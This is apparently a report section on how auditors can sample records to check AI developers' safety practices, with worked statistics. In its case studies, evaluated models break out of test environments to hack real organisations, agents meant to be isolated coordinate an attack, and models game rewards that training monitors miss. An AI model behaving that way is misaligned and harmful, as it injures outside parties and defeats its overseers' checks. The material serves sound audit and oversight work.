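In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) considers verification and auditing valuable but worries that people are discussing them too early. There are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control, and companies don't make structured safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Even with more access, an evaluator would not know what result would count as safe.

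Embedded evaluators could help develop those methods, because they can see failures that companies don't publish. OpenAI gives this as one purpose of its pilots. But Cotra argues that the field cannot build safety standards on opaque judgement, and heavy redactions leave other researchers with little besides such judgement to rely on.

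## Whether the examined parts can stand for the rest

Supporters of the three approaches disagree about when an auditor may treat the records they examined as evidence about the others. Statistical auditors rely on random selection, while the other two camps object that an AI developer's functions differ too much or change too fast. Each can be right about some kinds of record, because inference from a sample depends on five conditions, and an AI developer can fail any of them:

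- a complete list: every item the claim covers must be open to selection, which is not the case if the company's register omits internal research models;
- known chances of selection: the auditor must know how likely each item was to enter the sample, which is impossible if staff decide which logs to hand over;
- comparable items: the sample must come from the same kind of items as the conclusion covers, and artificial test prompts may differ from what customers write;
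- enough independent items: ten thousand transcripts carry little information if they all come from a few test environments, the simulated settings in which a model carries out tasks;
- a stable process: the company must keep working in the same way over the period the claim covers, but it may rewrite its evaluation harness or release checklist halfway through.

### Systems missing from the list

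Portfolio blindness is the error of judging a company by its most visible or best-behaved system, and it often begins with an incomplete list of the company's systems. Brundage and colleagues mention model weights that a company has copied to a data centre that a customer controls. A register of products might omit these copies. They add that auditors can easily examine what is simplest to read instead of what matters most for risk, often without meaning to.

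Brundage and colleagues describe a similar error about security, which they call boundary mismatch. A company may protect its public service well, with passwords, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, while leaving its training systems, code repositories and stored model weights comparatively exposed. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the public service's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. An auditor who sampled from a list of public products would never examine these internal systems.

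Simple arithmetic shows how quickly missing items outweigh sampling error. Let c be the share of the population that appears on the list, and b the highest defect rate that the sample leaves open for listed items. If every unlisted item could be defective, the highest possible rate for the whole population is

c × b + (1 − c)

Suppose the list covers 95% of a company's transcripts, and the auditor reads 300 listed transcripts chosen at random and finds no bad ones. The auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the listed transcripts are bad, but the rate for all transcripts could still be about 6%, because every unlisted transcript could be bad. Reading a hundred times as many listed transcripts would lower that maximum only to about 5%.

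### Testing whether the list is complete

Sampling from a list cannot show what is missing from it, so the PCAOB tells auditors to sample from a different source that would include the missing items. To look for unrecorded sales, for example, they select shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the sales records. An AI auditor could similarly select records of computing power, bills or access and check whether the models they relate to appear in the company's register.

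In compute accounting, the auditor tracks how a company used its computing power and checks whether the activities it disclosed explain the total. A gap may mean that the company didn't disclose a training run, or that it doesn't fully understand its own activities. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically hard, and expect auditors at lower assurance levels to take claims about compute largely on trust.

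Compute accounts reveal large omissions more reliably than small ones. Suppose a company used 10 million chip-hours in a year and its listed activities account for 9.8 million. The missing 2% might be idle machines or measurement error, and it is too little for a training run of a million chip-hours. But if adapting a model for a customer takes 2,000 chip-hours, the missing 200,000 would be enough for 100 unlisted adaptations. The example conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give for AAL-3 therefore rules out only undisclosed runs above an agreed size.

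Bills and access logs can help an auditor find smaller models that the register omits. A customer's invoice may name a missing version, and a log of requests shows which models people are using. The auditor could list the distinct model names in the access logs, draw 59 at random, and look for each in the register. If all 59 are there, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the names in the logs are missing from the register. Drawing from individual requests would work less well, because a few popular models will account for most requests.

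Auditors can also use two incomplete lists to estimate how many items are missing from both. Suppose the register has 50 model versions and the billing records have 40, of which 36 are also in the register. The register then covers about 90% of versions (36/40), which suggests a total of about 56 (50/0.9). The two lists together contain 54, so about two are probably missing from both. This estimate assumes that a version's absence from one list is unrelated to its absence from the other. Internal research models may well be in neither, and the true total would then be higher.

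To look for boundary mismatch, an auditor could start from the model weights and use storage logs to list every machine and account that has accessed them. But the PCAOB notes that sampling generally doesn't apply to controls that depend on separating people's duties and leave no documents. If a company bars the people who train a model from approving its release, for example, an auditor may have to rely on interviews and observation to learn whether staff follow the rule.

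### Unknown selection and changing procedures

An auditor can correct for unequal chances of selection only if those chances are known. Suppose a company keeps every transcript that its monitor flags and one in 100 of the others, chosen at random. Its archive holds 1,000 flagged transcripts, of which 100 are bad, and 1,000 unflagged ones, of which 10 are bad. The bad share of the archive is 5.5%. But each unflagged transcript in the archive represents 100 of the originals, so the estimate for all 101,000 original transcripts is 1,100 bad ones, or about 1.1%. The auditor couldn't make this correction if nobody had recorded the one-in-100 rule.

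If staff remove awkward transcripts before the auditor draws a sample, those transcripts have no chance of selection. An auditor who lets the company prepare the sample therefore can't assign a confidence level to the result, even if the staff acted in good faith.

Timing can exclude items too. An earlier version of the PCAOB standard recommended a selection method that could pick items from the entire period under audit. If an AI auditor draws the sample at the end of September, it cannot include releases from the last three months of the year, so staff could stop testing models in October without affecting the result.

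A random sample from all 12 months gives a fair estimate for the year even if procedures changed, but it may be a poor guide to current practice. If 2% of evaluations were faulty in the first half of the year and 10% in the second, a large sample would give a rate of about 6%, which is probably too optimistic as a prediction for next year. Separate samples from before and after each major change would show the difference.

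### Test prompts and real conversations

The requirement for comparable items is hard to meet when auditors write their own tests. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on one set of prompts places no upper limit on the failure rate for another set unless something links the two. In the extreme case, a model could pass a very large test and still fail most customers because it fails only on a kind of request that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all real use.

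Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful requests used as test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, prompts within the test sets had average scores of 0.18 and 0.19, while test prompts compared with real queries scored only about 0.06. The test sets were therefore poor samples of ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur did not test that because no large public collection of real attack traffic appears to exist.

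An auditor who needs a failure rate for ordinary customers can avoid this gap by sampling real conversations, if privacy rules allow it. Few of these will contain attempts to misuse the model, so the auditor would still need designed tests for dangerous requests, and would have to argue separately that real attackers would behave as the tests assume.

### How many independent transcripts?

Suppose an auditor reads 300 transcripts and finds nothing wrong. If they were a simple random sample of all the company's transcripts, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad. But setting up or learning a test environment takes time, so the auditor may instead pick ten environments out of hundreds and read 30 transcripts from each. Transcripts from the same environment share instructions, tools and scoring rules, and tend to succeed or fail together.

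Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intra-class correlation, ρ (rho). *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. If ρ is 0, transcripts from the same environment are no more alike than any others. If it is 1, the transcripts in each environment are either all good or all bad. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would carry as much information, is approximately

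n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of items examined and m is the number from each group. If groups differ in size, their average size is a reasonable substitute for m. The denominator is called the design effect.

With n = 300, m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 15.5 and the effective sample size is about 19. Using 19 instead of 300 in the zero-defect formula raises the highest defect rate consistent with the clean sample from 1% to about 14%.

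Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rule of thumb, and recommends methods that model the dependence directly. One is the beta-binomial model, in which each environment has its own defect rate, drawn from a continuous range. With ρ at 0.5, the limit under this model is about 7%. But the limit depends on the pattern of defects as well as on ρ. Suppose each environment is either sound or has a fault that spoils 57% of its transcripts. If 26% of environments had this fault, 15% of all transcripts would be bad and ρ would again be 0.5, yet ten environments drawn at random would all be free of the fault 5% of the time.

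The auditor can't learn either one from a clean sample. To estimate ρ, the auditor has to see whether bad transcripts occur together in the same environments, and a clean sample contains no bad transcripts. The auditor therefore has to assume a value, preferably one from earlier tests in which something went wrong.

Other tests of language models suggest that a ρ of 0.5 is high but not unrealistic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for related questions increased the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, in Anthropic models' scores. It was 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in ten languages, and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage. These ratios imply values of ρ of about 0.54, 0.28 and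 0.09. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a ρ of 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt, so its 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. None of these tests measured dangerous behaviour, which could be more or less clustered.

Related items also complicate published safety results. The model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model, reports that four of 328 test prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that the company sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. Readers can estimate from these figures that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts lead to such a response, but they can't estimate the share of responses that are harmful, because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Kaur found that none of nine public documents from frontier developers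 reported how strongly related results depended on one another.

Kaur applies the same reasoning to red-teaming. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, basing each on the one before, has run one trial rather than a hundred. An independent repetition would have to start again with a different operator or a fresh random seed, and without information from the earlier campaign.

### Fewer transcripts from more environments

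The auditor can reduce the effect of ρ by drawing many environments at random and reading a few transcripts from each. The table compares two ways to sample 300 transcripts. Its limits, calculated with the rule of thumb, are the highest defect rates consistent with a clean sample at 95% confidence.

| Assumed ρ | 10 environments, 30 from each: effective size | Limit | 100 environments, 3 from each: effective size | Limit |
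|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% | 250 | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 36 | 7.9% | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% | 150 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% | 100 | 3.0% |

With 100 environments, an auditor who guesses ρ badly will not be far wrong. With ten, the conclusion depends mostly on the guess.

Covering more environments costs more, but the auditor can save time by reading fewer transcripts in each. If preparing an environment costs A and reading one transcript costs B, the number to read from each environment to get the most information for a fixed budget is

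m = √[(A / B) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

Suppose preparing an environment takes two hours and reading a transcript takes five minutes. With ρ at 0.5, the best number of transcripts per environment is about five. The original plan of 30 transcripts from each of ten environments takes 45 hours and has an effective sample size of 19. Reading five from each of 18 environments takes 43.5 hours and has an effective sample size of 30, although it covers only 90 transcripts.

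The correction is unnecessary if the company has only ten environments, each with the same number of transcripts, and the claim concerns only those ten. An auditor who draws 30 transcripts at random from each has sampled every environment, so the 1% limit holds. The limit would fail again if the company used the result to predict the model's behaviour in an eleventh environment.

### The SWE-bench Verified audit

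In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified that illustrates what a directed sample can and cannot establish. The benchmark has 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. In each, a model has to fix a fault in existing code, and automated tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI chose the 500 from 1,699 candidates, each of which three software engineers had independently reviewed.

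OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a re-examination of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected other correct solutions. Another 26 had tests for features that the problem description didn't mention, and seven had miscellaneous faults.

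The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that at least 59.4% of "the benchmark's tasks" were flawed. The audit doesn't support that, because OpenAI examined only 138 of the 500 problems and deliberately chose ones that a model often failed. It shows that at least 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are flawed. The audit alone can't narrow the range between 16.4%, if the other 362 problems are all sound, and 88.8% (444 problems), if they are all flawed.

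The unexamined problems are probably less likely to have the flaws OpenAI was looking for. If a model regularly passes the tests for a problem, those tests can be passed. But models may pass unfair tests because they have seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and that every frontier model it examined could recall some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Choosing problems that models fail is also a poor way to find tests that accept wrong solutions, because models would tend to pass such tests.

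A small random sample of the other 362 problems would have removed much of this uncertainty. If the engineers had drawn 59 at random and found them all sound, they could have been 95% confident that at most 16 of the 362 were flawed. The range for the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark would then have narrowed to between 16.4% and 19.6%.

The directed sample was enough for OpenAI's purpose. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures reflected the models' limitations or flaws in the problems. If 82 problems are practically impossible to solve without having seen the answer, a model that hasn't seen the answers can score at most about 83.6%, however many flaws the other problems contain. The best models were already close to that limit. The directed sample was also more efficient than a random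 one, since a random sample of 138 would have included only about 23 flawed problems if the 82 were the only ones.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro. It later reported that frontier models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The findings on SWE-bench Verified can't be used to estimate how many of those 731 tasks are flawed, because the two benchmarks are different populations of tasks.

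### Stratified samples

In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the population into groups and draws at random from each. This combines deliberate coverage of the groups with random selection within them. The estimated overall defect rate is the average of the groups' sample defect rates, weighted by each group's share of the population. The PCAOB notes that sorting items into relatively uniform groups can also reduce the sample size needed.

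Suppose a company has 100,000 evaluation transcripts: 80,000 from a central testing team, 15,000 from product teams and 5,000 from a research team. The auditor can read 60. The table shows how high the defect rate could still be if all 60 are sound, with 95% confidence for each figure separately.

| Transcripts drawn from the three groups | Central team | Product teams | Research team | Whole company |
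|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size: 48, 9 and 3 | 6% | 28% | 63% | 5% |
| Equally: 20, 20 and 20 | 14% | 14% | 14% | 11% |

The proportional sample gives the stronger conclusion about the company as a whole, but establishes almost nothing about the research team. If that team's transcripts came from the most capable unreleased models, few people would accept a limit of 63%. The equal sample lowers it to 14% but weakens the conclusion about the whole company. To bring every group below 5%, the auditor would need 59 transcripts from each, or 177 in total. An auditor who wants a precise conclusion about each group needs a separate sample from each, and so gains little from the rule that sample size hardly depends on population size.

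### Can one department stand for another?

Random samples from the security department directly support conclusions only about security, because no item from the model evaluation department could have entered the sample. An auditor who extends the finding to model evaluation needs a reason to think that the two departments resemble each other.

The rules for certifying organisations with several sites require a reason to think that the sampled sites represent the rest. A certifier may sample sites only if they do very similar work and share a single management system. The IAF also requires a central function that can order corrections at every site. If the sites have separate management systems, the certifier must audit each one as if it were a separate organisation. An organisation that corrects a fault only at the site where auditors found it must justify that decision.

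Good record-keeping in an AI company's security department would be weak evidence about its evaluation team if the two had different managers, staff and software. The evidence would be stronger if both used the same approval system and that system blocked any action without a recorded sign-off. An auditor who tested the system would then learn about both groups, though only about their sign-offs. However, a fault in the shared system could affect both.

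Good results for each department may not show that the company as a whole is safe, because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a system made of safe components can still be unsafe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window might still cause harm when other software links it to a series of tools and lets it work for long periods. The PCAOB has a partial remedy for a similar problem in finance. If preventing an error takes a combination of controls, auditors treat the combination as one procedure and count a failure in any part as a deviation. An AI auditor could likewise use a complete release as the sampling unit and follow it through testing, filters, approval and monitoring.

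### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Auditors could test how far findings about one function carry over to another if they published defect rates by function. Suppose audits found serious defects in incident response at a third of companies, and defects in model evaluation at 60% of those companies and 15% of the others. Overall, 30% of companies would have a defect in model evaluation. If auditors found a company's incident response in good order, the chance of a defect in its model evaluation would fall from 30% to 15%. If the two kinds of defect were unrelated, the chance would stay at 30%, and auditors would have to examine each function separately.

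To have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference as large as that between 60% and 15%, researchers would need, by a standard calculation, about 17 companies whose incident response is defective and 17 whose is not. There are fewer frontier developers than that, and five yearly audits of one company would not count as five companies, because their results are related. Researchers would probably have to include smaller AI developers and then show that these resemble the largest ones.

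Auditors could get useful evidence sooner by writing down predictions about the condition of functions they haven't examined, then auditing a few of those functions at random. If their predictions were no more accurate than guessing the average defect rate, they would have little justification for extending findings from one department to another. For transcripts, they could publish the number of environments, the number of transcripts from each and, where failures occurred, an estimate of ρ. Later auditors would then have measured values to use when their own samples contained no failures.

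## Defects that sampling tends to miss

A sample can meet all five of those conditions and still show no sign of a serious problem at the company. Auditors miss some defects by chance, which a larger sample makes less likely. They miss others however many items they read, because no single item shows the defect. Both can happen even when the list of items is complete and nobody at the company is hiding anything.

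Suppose a company has made 300 releases and an auditor draws some of them at random. The table gives the chance of finding each of five problems.

| Problem | 30 releases | 150 releases | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff skipped a required test for 30 releases | 96% | over 99% | 100% |
| Managers approved one release despite alarming results | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Staff tested one version and approved another, once, and the auditor draws test files and approval files separately | 1% | 25% | 100%, if the auditor compares the files |
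| The scoring program makes every model look safer than it is, and the auditor relies on the scores | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The test does not measure the danger in question, and the auditor checks only that staff ran it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An auditor who reads more releases will eventually find the bad approval, and will also find the mismatched version if they compare the two files. Reading more releases will never expose the faulty scoring program or the irrelevant test, because every release looks sound by the measure the auditor is using. The recognition probability for those two defects is zero.

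### One error behind every score

A shared-cause defect is a single fault in a common tool, assumption or supplier that affects many items at once. METR found one in its own work in March 2026. METR measures AI models by their 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks at which the model should succeed half the time. When METR corrected a mistake in the calculation, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

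METR (2026) explains the calculation. Each model attempts about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and METR fits a curve to the success rates:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to use the curve that best fits the results, but until March 3 its program also subtracted a penalty for large values of β, so the fitted curves were slightly too shallow.

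For a strong model, a shallower curve means a longer horizon. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks. Its curve falls to 50% at nine hours if β is 1, and at 11.5 hours if β is 0.9.

An auditor who reran the attempts would have got similar success rates and, using the same program, a similarly inflated horizon. Making 80 attempts at each task instead of eight wouldn't have helped, because the formula uses only the success rate on each task and gives it a fixed weight. Adding more tasks would at best have reduced the penalty's effect without revealing it. METR's confidence intervals could not reveal the penalty either, because METR calculates them by randomly resampling tasks and attempts and applying the same formula to each sample.

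The auditor could have found the mistake by testing the program directly, for example by running it on made-up results for an imaginary model with a horizon of exactly nine hours and checking whether it returned nine hours.

The scores also share an assumption about how long the tasks take people. METR (2026) measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By METR's analysis, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. If the long tasks are shorter than METR thinks, the horizons of all the strongest models will be too long. Comparing the models with each other won't reveal this error, but timing more people on those tasks would.

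Sampling error can be larger than shared errors, though. METR's results are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of that uncertainty. A bigger sample of tasks would reduce it.

### An open connection at a shared contractor

A supplier can also be the shared cause. In July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found six in which a model had reached the internet and broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in total. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were trying to retrieve hidden data in fictional scenarios and had been told they had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor whose test environments it was using, knew that the machines were online.

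Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incident that several of its customers shared to one scenario, in which the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Anthropic's other two incidents involved different scenarios but the same unintended internet access. If three auditors had each passed one of these developers by relying on Irregular's description of its environments, all three reports would have depended on the same unchecked assumption.

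Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of 3,000 runs would have had a 12% chance of including any of the six, and a 95% chance would have required a sample of about 55,000. Even if the sample had included one, the reader might not have recognised the incident. Irregular says that the incidents usually came late in a run, often hundreds of turns in. The logs also contained many attacks that the exercise called for, so ordinary monitoring software would have flagged much legitimate activity.

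The open connection was much easier to find than the break-ins because it was presumably there in every run on the affected machines, including those whose transcripts looked normal. An auditor, or the company itself, could have tested for it by trying to reach an outside address from each type of machine before the evaluation began. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Irregular wants to recheck each scenario before every run, because someone may register a website under a fictional company's name after the designers' first check.

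Anthropic found the incidents quickly once it knew what to look for. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21. Anthropic started its search on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April.

Auditing the contractor once and sharing the result with all its customers would be cheaper than having each developer's auditor find the same fault separately. It would also show how far the fault had spread. The Record noted that Irregular's account did not give the total number of incidents, so an auditor of one customer could not have worked it out.

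### A training error in 8% of episodes

Whether an auditor finds a defect with a shared cause can depend entirely on the sampling unit, as an error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, shows.

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one attempt at a task, and a program decides its reward. The model usually writes out its reasoning first, and developers can read this chain of thought for signs that the model intends to misbehave. They generally try to keep the chain of thought from the reward program, because a model whose rewards depend on its written reasoning might learn to leave those signs out.

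Anthropic disclosed in its risk report on Mythos Preview that a technical error had given the reward program access to the chain of thought in about 8% of episodes. The affected episodes were all in three areas of training: operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error had affected two earlier models. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed the final model's reasoning, but thought it had plausibly affected the model's ability to keep secrets.

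Suppose the training had 30 such areas and the error affected most episodes in three of them. The table compares four ways an auditor could have looked for the error.

| What the auditor examines | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|
| 100 transcripts of the model's work, drawn at random | Close to zero: about eight are affected, but they look normal |
| 100 reward inputs (the exact text the reward program received), drawn at random | Over 99.9% |
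| 100 reward inputs, 20 from each of five areas drawn at random | 43% |
| The finished model's test scores | Close to zero |

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that reading 100 random reward inputs would probably have exposed the error, if the reviewer had known that the chain of thought should not be there. A reviewer who didn't know this could have read an affected input and seen nothing wrong.

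An earlier, separate error had exposed the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01% of samples. A random check of 100 reward inputs would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected sample. But the affected samples were concentrated near the end of training, and Redwood Research suggests directing some checks at the stages that influence the model most.

It also proposes testing the reward program directly by taking a random set of episodes, changing only the chain of thought, and checking whether the reward changes. Software could run this test on every environment. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in the earlier models should have taken a few hours of work, and that building a process to catch such errors fairly reliably should have taken a couple of person-weeks. It says that its account of what happened inside Anthropic is speculation, and notes that the company's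 risk report relied little on being able to read the chain of thought.

### Faults between functions

Some defects lie in how two sound parts fit together. Brundage and colleagues call this non-compositional safety. They point out that strong controls around a model with dangerous abilities may keep the risk low, so an auditor who examines only the model could also overestimate it.

Suppose an evaluation team tests version 3.1 of a model and records the results correctly. A product team then adjusts the model to make version 3.2. The release committee approves version 3.2 based on the tests of version 3.1, with all the required signatures. An auditor who reads only the test file or only the approval file will find nothing wrong.

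Item-by-item sampling is a poor way to find such a mismatch because the auditor needs both files to see it. If the company has 60 releases and the auditor draws ten test files and, separately, ten approval files, the chance of getting both files for the one bad release is 1/6 × 1/6, or about 3%. If the auditor instead draws ten releases and reads both files for each, the chance is 1/6, or about 17%, for the same amount of reading. When a fault involves three files, the chance is about 0.5% if the auditor draws each type of file separately and still about 17% if the auditor draws whole releases.

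End-to-end tracing takes this further. The auditor picks one release and follows it through every function that handled it:

- identify the exact version that customers are using, by its digital fingerprint;
- find the approval for that version, and what the people who signed it had read;
- find the tests behind those documents, and confirm that they ran on the same version with the same filters and tools;
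- check the test environment, including anything a contractor supplied;
- go back to the training run, and forward to the monitoring that began after release.

At each handover, the auditor writes down what one team assumed about another's work and asks the other team for evidence. If a handover is faulty for every release, tracing a single release can reveal the fault. One trace can't show how often an occasional fault occurs, so an auditor who wants a rate has to trace several releases chosen at random.

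The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved a fault of this kind. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what OpenAI's agents did during the tests. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own cybersecurity task, and meant to keep them fully isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

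An auditor who assumed the agents were isolated would naturally check each transcript separately for whether that agent had behaved well. A message from another agent might not have looked like a breach, because OpenAI allows some agents to delegate work to one another. If there were 30,000 agents, a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had only about a 1 in 91,000 chance of including both the sender's and the recipient's transcripts for a given message.

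The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages. They relied heavily on matching each message to the agents that wrote and read it, which let them see large joint projects. In 30 randomly chosen transcripts, nine agents had at some point received work that originated with the same coordinating agent, a pattern that no single transcript would have shown.

The tasks contributed to the problem. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and in doing so found each other. An auditor who examined only the test might have concluded that some scores were too low, and one who examined only the infrastructure might have treated contact between agents as a minor weakness. Finding the combined fault required running many agents at once on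 the real tasks and checking whether anything passed between them.

### One bad decision among hundreds

A random sample can miss a severe defect that occurs only once, even if the defect is obvious to anyone who reads the record. If one of 300 release decisions was reckless, a random sample of 59 has a 20% chance of including it, and the auditor would need to sample 285 for a 95% chance. A miss would be the kind of bad luck that statistical auditors describe, but making it unlikely requires reading nearly every decision.

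The usual conclusion from a clean sample also provides little evidence about such a decision. If all 59 were sound, an auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 13 of the 300 were bad. Thirteen misfiled forms would hardly matter, but releasing one model that helps people make weapons could matter more than all the company's other defects combined.

An auditor can rank the 300 decisions by the worst harm each could have caused and read every file near the top. Software can check a few facts about all 300, such as whether the tests finished before the release date, but these checks won't catch bad judgement.

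Testing each prompt only a few times can miss rare failures in a model's answers. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for prompts that produce no bad responses in five attempts but do in longer testing. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing five attempts, and a 95% chance of failing at least once in 150, the number used for one of the paper's test sets. Giving 1,000 such prompts 150 attempts each would take 150,000 responses. The paper therefore scores each prompt by how likely it seems to fail, so that testers can focus on the highest-scoring ones. Testing only the top 10% would take 15,000 responses but would miss any failing prompts ranked lower.

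Testers can also make the failures more common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples failures under conditions that amplify them and then estimates how often they would occur normally. In a simple version, a failure that is 100 times as common under amplification counts as one hundredth of a failure. Most of the paper's main estimates were close to a direct count. On more realistic programming tasks, where a failure could take several forms, amplification sometimes produced few of the forms that occur normally. One estimation method's results were then far too low, or far too high when one rare failure happened to turn up.

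Neither method applies to release decisions, which an auditor can't repeat 150 times.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

When staff correctly carry out a test that doesn't measure the risk, even a complete audit of the records finds nothing wrong.

The release of Mythos Preview inside Anthropic is a possible example. The company admitted it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first allowed staff to use it. The most worrying behaviour in the early pilot appeared when staff used the model in complex settings, not in the evaluation suite. Monitoring during training had shown some loosely similar behaviour, but it was unclear what this would mean in real use. An auditor who checked whether staff had run the evaluation suite correctly could have passed the release.

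Anthropic acknowledges that none of its capability evaluations directly tests the tasks it worries about, such as secretly copying a model's weights or undermining safety research, so it has to infer those abilities from related ones.

Recreating a known failure does not fully solve this. Anthropic later reproduced its July incidents in simulated environments. The models took harmful actions there too, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the company was cautious about what the results implied for real systems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much outside the settings in which evaluators tested the model. He still considers the evidence useful, and thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks to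 pursue some very long-term goal.

A test can also be of the right type but too short. According to NPR, SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for evaluating the Astra model's biological capabilities, but SecureBio got four. Under the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, at least 20 are often necessary. A file recording that an outside expert finished an evaluation would look complete whether the work took four days or 20.

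Readers can make the same error by mistaking a sound measure for a measure of something else. METR (2026) warns that a model's time horizon is not how long it can work independently. An auditor could confirm every detail of an eight-hour time horizon and still be wrong to conclude that the model would stop being dangerous after working alone for eight hours.

An auditor can check a test by running it on a system known to have the dangerous property. If the claim is that a model can't write working attacks, the auditor can turn off the safeguards on a model that has already written some and give it the same test. If that model also passes as harmless, passing is no evidence for the claim. The auditor can also compare past test results with what happened in use, by listing the serious incidents of the last year and asking whether any earlier test result should have raised concern about each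 one.

Auditors can also make this mistake in their own work. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an AI system instructed to use the overlap between several document collections to estimate how many distinct documents they contained. In its first attempt, the system named the right method but instead scaled up a small sample, and never used the overlap data it had downloaded. An auditor who checked only whether the report named a suitable method would have passed it.

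### Planting known defects

Auditors can plant known defects to estimate how many genuine ones their reviewers missed. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 evaluation records, and the auditor has secretly added 20 faulty ones. The reviewer catches 15 of the 20, so the estimated chance of recognizing a defect is 75%. If the reviewer also finds six genuine defects among the 200, the estimated total of genuine defects is 6 / 0.75, or eight.

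Twenty planted items give only a rough estimate. Catching 15 of them is consistent with a recognition probability from 51% to 91%, which would put the true number of defects between about 7 and 12.

Anthropic tested its training monitors in a similar way. It gave them realistic reward hacks, which are ways for a model to collect a reward without doing the task as intended. The company reports that the monitors flagged about 90% of these hacks often enough that they would have counted as a severe issue if they had occurred in training.

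The monitors missed the other 10% of the hacks. They did not reliably notice when a model did only the part of a task that would be graded, or when it stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. An auditor could correct for these misses by multiplying every count by 1/0.9 if the mixture of hacks resembled the one tested. If training had produced mostly confident wrong answers, the correction would be far too small. Auditors should therefore report the recognition rate separately for each type of planted defect.

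Known cases that turn up by accident can also show that a search misses some defects. Wijk and colleagues used AI models to search their transcripts for records that agents had altered. The search flagged 96 transcripts but missed several cases the investigators already knew about, so they concluded that the true number was probably somewhat higher.

Planting also works for faults in shared components and faults between functions, although this is an inference from tests of individual records. An auditor could give one harmless test environment an internet connection and see whether the check before each run detects the connection. With the company's agreement, the auditor could also submit a dummy release whose tests cover the wrong version and see whether the approval system stops it. The dummy has to be realistic enough that staff don't recognise it, and somebody has to make sure it never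 reaches customers.

### What two reviewers both missed

Comparing the defects that two reviewers find lets us estimate the total without planted items, just as we can estimate the number of models by comparing two incomplete lists. Suppose both reviewers separately read the same 200 evaluation records. Reviewer A finds 24 defects and reviewer B finds 20, including 15 that A also found. Together they have found 24 + 20 − 15 = 29 defects.

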